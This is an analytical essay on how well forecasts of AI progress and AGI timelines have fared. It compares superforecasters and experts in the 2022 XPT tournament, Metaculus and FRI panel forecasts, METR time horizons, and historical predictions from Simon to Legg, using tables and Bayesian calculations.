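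People who expected AGI soon also failed to predict it. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas.

Someone who agreed with the 2016 respondents that mathematics would be one of the last things machines mastered can now either keep that order and conclude that AGI must be very close, or conclude that the order was wrong. The second conclusion is more reasonable, because the researchers expected machines to fold shirts 45 years before they proved theorems, but machines proved theorems first.

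## What trained forecasters expected, and whether accuracy on near questions carries over to AGI

AI Impacts picked its respondents for their knowledge of machine learning, and their skill at forecasting was unknown. Superforecasters have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions settled within a year or two, but they usually have no special knowledge of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters and subject experts the same questions about threats to humanity. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts.

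### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on nuclear weapons, disease or risks to humanity in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated them, first within their own group and later in mixed teams, and revised their numbers along the way. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), far more than people usually give a survey. The organisers also gave prizes for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

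Unlike forecasts about 2024, forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them. For distant questions the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predict what other skilled forecasters will say and earn more the closer they come. The hope is that participants who can't confer will find it easiest to match each other by looking for the true answer. But the method rewards them for knowing the prevailing opinion, so it gives them only a weak incentive to notice if that opinion is wrong.

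By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems for secondary-school pupils | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
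| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Questions about passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal score in the contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average the superforecasters had given 9.7% to what happened and the experts 24.6%.

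The tournament participants' low forecasts for MATH are hard to excuse, because a similar forecast had just proved far too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. That result came out as the tournament was starting, and participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

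Experts don't always predict better than superforecasters, either. In a later contest of Steinhardt's, for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated it even more.

### The other questions

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have fallen around the bottom 3% of participants.

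However, despite months of discussion and the offer of prize money, individual participants didn't beat two simple rules. One rule assumes that nothing will change, and the other continues the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

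Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

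So the participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two fields had different experts, but the pattern is still a reason for caution, because someone who knew nothing about AI in particular and expected every field to move faster than superforecasters predicted would have got the same mixed results.

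### How far four results should move a reader

Suppose a reader trusted the two groups equally in 2022. If the four results were independent, the ratios in the last column of the table would multiply:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

The reader would then favour the experts by 65 to 1, which amounts to 98.5% confidence that theirs were the probabilities to trust.

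But the results aren't independent, and neither were the items on Brooks's list. All four tests depended heavily on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who underestimated that would do badly on all of them.

At the opposite extreme, the four results count as a single observation. Its strength is then roughly the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$65^{1/4}\approx 2.8$$

Odds of 2.8 to 1 amount to 74% confidence. The right odds are probably closer to 2.8 than to 65. They should be a little higher than 2.8 because Olympiad gold was partly a separate event, requiring new training methods as well as larger models. But they should also be reduced a bit, because the four AI results are the ones on which the experts did especially well, and across all 38 questions the experts had no real advantage.

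This calculation also compares only two groups, so it can only move a reader from one group's view toward the other's, and both groups expected slower progress than occurred. A third forecaster who had said 50% for every test would have beaten the experts by 31 to 1, a ratio inflated by the same overcounting, and might have had no insight at all. The results are better evidence that both groups underestimated language models than that either group understood them.

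### What the same people said about AGI

The organisers asked about AGI in several ways during the tournament, and again in a survey just after it.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI", 50% date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| "Advanced AI", 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Nick Bostrom says so by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
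| Nick Bostrom says so by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

"Advanced AI" meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play. The later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a change equally profound. Later dates make sense for this definition because it is much harder to meet.

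Definitions can't explain everything, though. In the later survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second number should be at least as large as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at keeping their forecasts consistent, but on AGI they were about as inconsistent as the researchers who dated "tasks" and "occupations" 77 years apart.

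Months of argument didn't bring the AI experts together. As the tournament went on, the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI became 38% less spread out, while the AI experts' dates became 35% more spread out. (Only nine AI experts answered that question, and only five answered the one about Bostrom, so one person changing their mind could move these figures a lot.)

Hadshar also quotes at length from the teams' written reasons. Forecasters who gave late dates pointed out that AI was about 75 years old and had disappointed optimists many times. They doubted that making networks larger would keep improving them, or expected AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough. One team granted that narrow systems were progressing much faster than experts had predicted, but added that this "is not the same as AGI". Another admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future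 advances of AI".

Other trained forecasters thought AGI was much more likely to come soon. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had just given Bostrom's announcement a 1% chance. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but the gap is so large that what superforecasters think about AGI still depends heavily on which ones you ask.

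A reader who trusted superforecasters and AI experts equally would have put the chance of Bostrom announcing AGI by 2050 at 33%, halfway between 20.5% and 46%. The earlier odds of 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favour raise this to 39%, and even the greatly inflated odds of 65 to 1 raise it only to 46%. Both adjustments assume that the group with better probabilities for MATH and MMLU also has better probabilities for AGI, which is disputed.

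### Does being right about milestones make someone credible about AGI?

The best argument that some accuracy carries over is that people usually base both forecasts on the same view of the world. Someone who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance by 2025 and AGI a 1% chance by 2030 probably got both numbers from a general sense that AI moves slowly. Once the first forecast looks too low, the second loses much of its support, even though its deadline hasn't passed.

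How much it loses depends on why the first forecast failed. AGI needs many abilities, and it arrives with the last of them:

$$T_{\text{AGI}}=\max(T_1,T_2,\dots,T_k)$$

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2022 that machines would master research mathematics in 2030 and good judgment, the last ability needed for AGI, in 2050. Machines then master mathematics in 2026, in half the expected time. If the forecaster underestimated the speed of AI progress in general, judgment should also take half as long and arrive in 2036. If mathematics was just easier than it looked, the forecast for judgment, and therefore AGI, should stay at 2050.

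Both kinds of error seem to have occurred. Language models beat expectations on so many tasks that researchers in 2022 must have underestimated the speed of progress, at least for work on text. But if AI in general had moved at twice the expected pace, robots would have been folding laundry years ago. A sensible revised forecast would fall between 2036 and 2050, but nobody has a good method for choosing a date within that range.

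Most of the milestones that forecasters got wrong also have answers that a computer or an answer key can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on MATH and still be unable to predict when machines will design tests or judge arguments well.

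### The tournament's own test

To see whether accuracy was linked to long-term beliefs, the Institute scored the participants on the 38 settled questions, divided them into four equal groups from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

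Critics of AGI forecasting can take some comfort from this result, but it doesn't show that near-term accuracy fails to carry over. The Institute compared near-term accuracy with opinions about the risk by 2100, and nobody can yet check whether those opinions are accurate. Agreement among the good forecasters would have been useful guidance, but they didn't all agree, so scores on the 38 questions can't settle the matter.

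The result also concerns how risky people think AGI is, not when they expect it. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 may think it less dangerous than someone who expects it in 2080 does. Accuracy could therefore be related to the dates people forecast for AGI even if it isn't related to their risk estimates.

A real relation could also have been too faint to see. Luck affects every score based on a few dozen questions, and it weakens any correlation:

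$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Here reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that comes from skill. The Institute's 38 questions ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen, and many participants had similar scores, so 30% is a reasonable guess for reliability. A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as only about 0.16. With 169 people the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way, and wider on questions that only some of them answered, so the tournament could rule out a strong link but not a moderate one.

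The people who disagree most about AI risk don't expect near-term questions to settle much of their disagreement. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. It asked them to find the questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

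The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. If he says by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.91}\approx 1.09$$

which is next to nothing. (The whole question also hangs on the opinion of one philosopher, who might have his own view of what counts.)

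A bad record on AI milestones seems a good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence about AGI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad medal that it went on to win, so their 1% chance of AGI by 2030 deserves much less weight. Even an accurate record on milestones is a poor reason to adopt someone's AGI date, because the date depends on abilities that the milestones didn't test.

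### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and be scored on them, has the longest continuous record of AGI dates. People often mix up two of its questions when they say its forecast fell from 2055 to about 2030. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), dates from January 2020 and requires a machine to do well on a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. The harder one requires a machine to pass a tougher Turing test, score well in many academic subjects and in programming, and build a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari with robot hands. A post preserved on Longterm Wiki lists these conditions.

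| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2055 | No figure |
| After GPT-3, 2020 | 2033 | No figure |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | No figure |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | No figure |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast for the easier question moved unevenly from 2055 to 2027. According to Alexander, users took about 20 years off the date after GPT-3, added about 15 back for no obvious reason, and then cut it sharply again around April 2022. That spring Google published its language model PaLM, and DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks. Both mostly confirmed what GPT-3 had already suggested, that networks would keep improving as they got larger. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the wider public but hardly changed the forecast.

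Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently joined OpenAI, thought people often change their dates around the time of a famous result because the result makes them think again. If so, some of the movement reflects when users were paying attention more than what they had learned.

There is a way to check whether a forecaster is swinging about too much. Let $p_t$ be the stated chance, at time $t$, that AGI arrives by some fixed year. For someone who uses evidence properly, the squared changes should add up, on average, over the whole life of the question, to

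$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the first forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that the date changes of 2020 to 2022 corresponded to a chance of 35%, then 60%, then 40%, then 75% for AGI by 2040. The squared changes come to 0.225, and the formula allows 0.2275. The users would have spent nearly the whole allowance in a little over two years, without the question being anywhere near settled. A single forecaster can exceed the average honestly, if the news really is dramatic. But going down 20 years and back up 15 doesn't look like that.

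The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the earliest date the Metaculus forecast reached, January 2026. That date has passed and the question is still unresolved, so the crowd's 2023 forecast was too early. Its 2020 forecast was far too late, judging by its later forecasts. In October 2026, Metaculus users put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed, presumably because some thought an existing system would pass the tests if someone ran them.

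The forecast for the harder question has been much steadier. It was already about the middle of 2030 when the post on Longterm Wiki appeared, some time after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. By October 2026 it had moved to 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The date got slightly later even though machines had meanwhile solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. This is not very surprising, because the question also requires a machine to assemble a toy Ferrari, and proving theorems doesn't help with that. The date people quote as "when Metaculus expects AGI" may therefore be a forecast of when robots will be dexterous enough.

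Metaculus users have shown some skill at forecasting AI. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared their forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. The users beat the formula by 1.25 points across all the questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. (Alexander describes the second improvement as about half the first, but it is 70% of it.) AI may be harder to forecast than elections, or the site may ask harder questions about it. Nearly all of these questions come due within a few years, so the scores don't test the users' AGI dates, which remain as untested as the superforecasters' dates.

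### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), there had been little systematic work on the full range of expert views. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the members' answers to questions about AGI, given between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

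The Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile by 2025 standards. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

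The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The phrase "assuming that it happens" is easy to lose. A person who gives 80% to AGI this century and a conditional median of 2050 thinks the chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.80\times 0.50=40\%$$

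The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the experts' figures. So the panel's experts were more cautious than the headline year suggests, and more cautious than the researchers surveyed in 2023, who expected machines to be better than people at every task, including physical ones, by 2047.

By 2026, superforecasters expected AGI much sooner than they had in 2022, when they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the newer definition leaves out physical work and the two groups of forecasters weren't identical. But superforecasters had previously expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, and by 2026 their forecasts were slightly earlier than the experts'.

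Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists makes the question possible to settle, but it also makes each answer partly a forecast of colleagues' opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) identified a related problem in an earlier survey. The Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, asked what share of the panel would choose each description, and reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that share. The Institute corrected its wording, and the AGI question avoids the problem by asking for a probability directly.

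Bouchard also complained that the "slow" description was already close to AGI. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some panel members thought machines had already reached that level. If experts can't agree on what machines could do in 2025, their vote on whether AGI exists may come years before or after machines meet the definition.

### How the panel's nearer forecasts have fared

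The panel also forecast METR's measure of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to both year-end forecasts.

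The experts' forecast was defensible because it roughly extrapolated the long-run trend, a method that individual forecasters failed to beat in the tournament. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. But one model produced most of eight months' growth in three weeks. At the same pace, the record would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel and had forecast 6 hours, thought in October that this was on track.

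The experts' forecasts for later years are stranger. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in the middle of 2030, it takes nearly three years to double, about five times as long as usual. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown. At seven months per doubling, Mythos's successors would reach eight hours around February 2027. The experts' date looks more like the guesswork behind Platt's law than a reasoned forecast, though they may have had good reasons to expect progress to stall.

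METR's exact hours are somewhat uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make any single horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Mythos's horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. The panel was forecasting METR's published number, so its forecast was still too low, but the uncertainty matters for judging what the model can really do.

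People who follow the measure closely also underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon, which is always longer than the 80% one, would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast "much too conservative" with ten months of the year left.

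The panel also guessed too low on measures other than METR's. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump is less impressive in that light, but the forecast was still about five years too late. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July.

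Some groups of forecasters do better than this. The median forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly close. But the panel's misses on AI ability were nearly all in the same direction, and its members have only partly changed their minds in response. The Institute asked 264 panel members twice between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

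The Institute plans to identify the panel members who were most accurate on questions like the programming one and examine their views on other topics. This should be more informative than the 2022 comparison, because the panel has given dates for AGI as well as views on its effects. If the accurate members give much earlier dates than the rest, readers will have some reason to move their own dates earlier, unless those members also expected too much of everything else.

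## How forecasts of early AGI have fared

People who expected AGI soon also made forecasts that can be checked, and the early ones did badly. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. It made four forecasts for the next ten years, reprinted in Conversable Economist (2020): a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would admire a computer's music, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast took forty years to come true. The theorem forecast took 39 if we generously count the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra that a program proved in 1996 but a person had come up with.

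In an exchange of e-mails from the year after Deep Blue's victory (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He deserves some credit for naming feats that machines eventually achieved. But he predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, which was thirty years too early.

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). Muehlhauser read many old forecasts in context and thinks this one was less extreme than it sounds. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment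 or serving customers face to face.

Simon expected people to still have jobs in 1980, but this softens his forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. People can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon still expected machines to be *able* to do all the jobs people had in 1980, and machines could not do them.

The statistician I. J. Good made more careful forecasts, but they were also wrong. In 1959 he thought it "odds on" that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a century, and guessed that, if so, it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he put the date at 1994, give or take ten years.

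All of these dates have passed, but Good had left room for being wrong. Suppose "odds on" meant 60%, and that he gave a 10% chance of missing the upper end of his 1959 range, which was 1989. Then he gave the actual outcome, no such machine by 1989, a probability of

$$1-0.6\times 0.9=46\%$$

That isn't a bad forecast, and it is far better than a flat statement that machines would do any work by 1980.

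### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that the vast majority of early papers don't mention how long it would take. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". This quotation, the most extravagant of the period, may have been invented. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

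Other well-informed people disagreed at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. When Minsky offered in 1961 to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. A 2015 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that forty hours of reading would have persuaded him of Shannon's view, though he admits that he can't forget what happened next.

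Milder optimism was widespread. According to Muehlhauser's figures for Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that, though some accounts give a smaller share for the last group. So nearly three in five expected such machines by 2022.

But researchers didn't go on promising AGI in every decade. Only three of the individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined date from between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other against overselling. People who say that experts have been wrongly predicting imminent AGI for seventy years are mostly thinking of one early episode.

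### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of old forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a charity Yudkowsky had co-founded, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year of a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. A survey of dozens of people therefore counted as much as one journalist's guess.

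Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions, or 34%, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. As a rough comparison, if people spread their guesses evenly by order of magnitude between 5 and 100 years, the share in that range would be

$$\frac{\ln(25/16)}{\ln(100/5)}\approx 15\%$$

The cluster looks real, and it resembles Platt's law, though the predicted wait is slightly shorter. The study found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

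The study's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column the study apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the data.

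| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected a wait of over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups differ greatly. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take up the subject, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that publishers favour optimistic predictions. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sets of people: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and the subjects of one series of interviews.

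*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, repeated the finding about experts nine years after Grace corrected it.

### What later forecasters actually said

Several recent verdicts turn on a few words, so the table gives the wording wherever possible.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than" radiologists | 2021, or 2026 | Wrong about the job; arguable about reading images |
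| Elon Musk, 2019 | "over a million cars with full self-driving" in a year | 2020 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong in general; about right at his own company, by his account |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years" | End of 2019 | More than two years late |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | 2028 | Pending |
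| Ray Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | 2029 | Pending; a short version has been passed |

Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling his forecast "completely obvious". A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, includes his caveat that "it might be ten years". Those ten years ended in November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

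In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, suggests judging the forecast separately from the advice. Even if software had read scans better than people by 2021, hospitals would still have needed doctors to carry out procedures and talk to patients. Hinton had also once refused to forecast anything more than five years ahead, saying that nobody can see further, but his radiology forecast was wrong even at five years.

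Musk's forecast is the easiest to check. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, one of Hanson's experts, found that it had not come true two years later, despite attempts to redefine "full self-driving". Musk promised cars that drove themselves, so only a lenient judge would count Tesla's product of that name, which a driver has to supervise.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations. He added that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code, which could hardly prove wrong given the "may". In October 2025 he said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Most of the world's programmers were far below that figure. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so it is hard to judge whether the forecast came true.

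Kurzweil's forecast, by contrast, could come true too easily. GPT-4.5 has already passed a five-minute Turing test. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029 under rules that give judges two hours with each candidate. It is fairer to judge his forecast by those rules.

### Legg's fixed date

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept to roughly the same date for at least fifteen years. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes his forecast of a "proto-AGI", meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came closest in May 2022, though it couldn't hear. That was a little over two years later than Legg had predicted in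 an eight-year forecast, which is a good result by the standards of AGI forecasting.

On 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. This sounds like the forecast of 2011, but it is much bolder. A straight line between his original 10% and 50% gives 46% by the start of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the same numbers imply that the chance of its arriving during 2027 is only

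$$\frac{0.50-0.46}{1-0.46}\approx 7\%$$

To go from 7% to 65%, he needs evidence that favours imminent AGI by about 25 to 1. He may well have it, given what happened in mathematics in 2026. "Minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011. Either way, people who praise him for never changing his forecast overlook how much he has changed it. If 2027 ends without AGI, he will have given that outcome a 35% chance, which would not be a bad forecast.

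### The forecasts for 2025

The best test of forecasts by people who expect AGI soon is a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what would happen that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. They were mainly followers of the site, and most were fairly new to AI. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
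|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
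| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right, and those that missed badly were too low. Some participants had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Even so, expecting AGI soon hadn't led participants to overestimate what models would do within a year.

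Revenue surprised the forecasters most. The starting figure was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue rate had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But applying the same growth to the correct figure would still have given a forecast of only about $22 billion. The forecasters also expected the public to be three times as worried about technology as it was, perhaps because they were very worried themselves.

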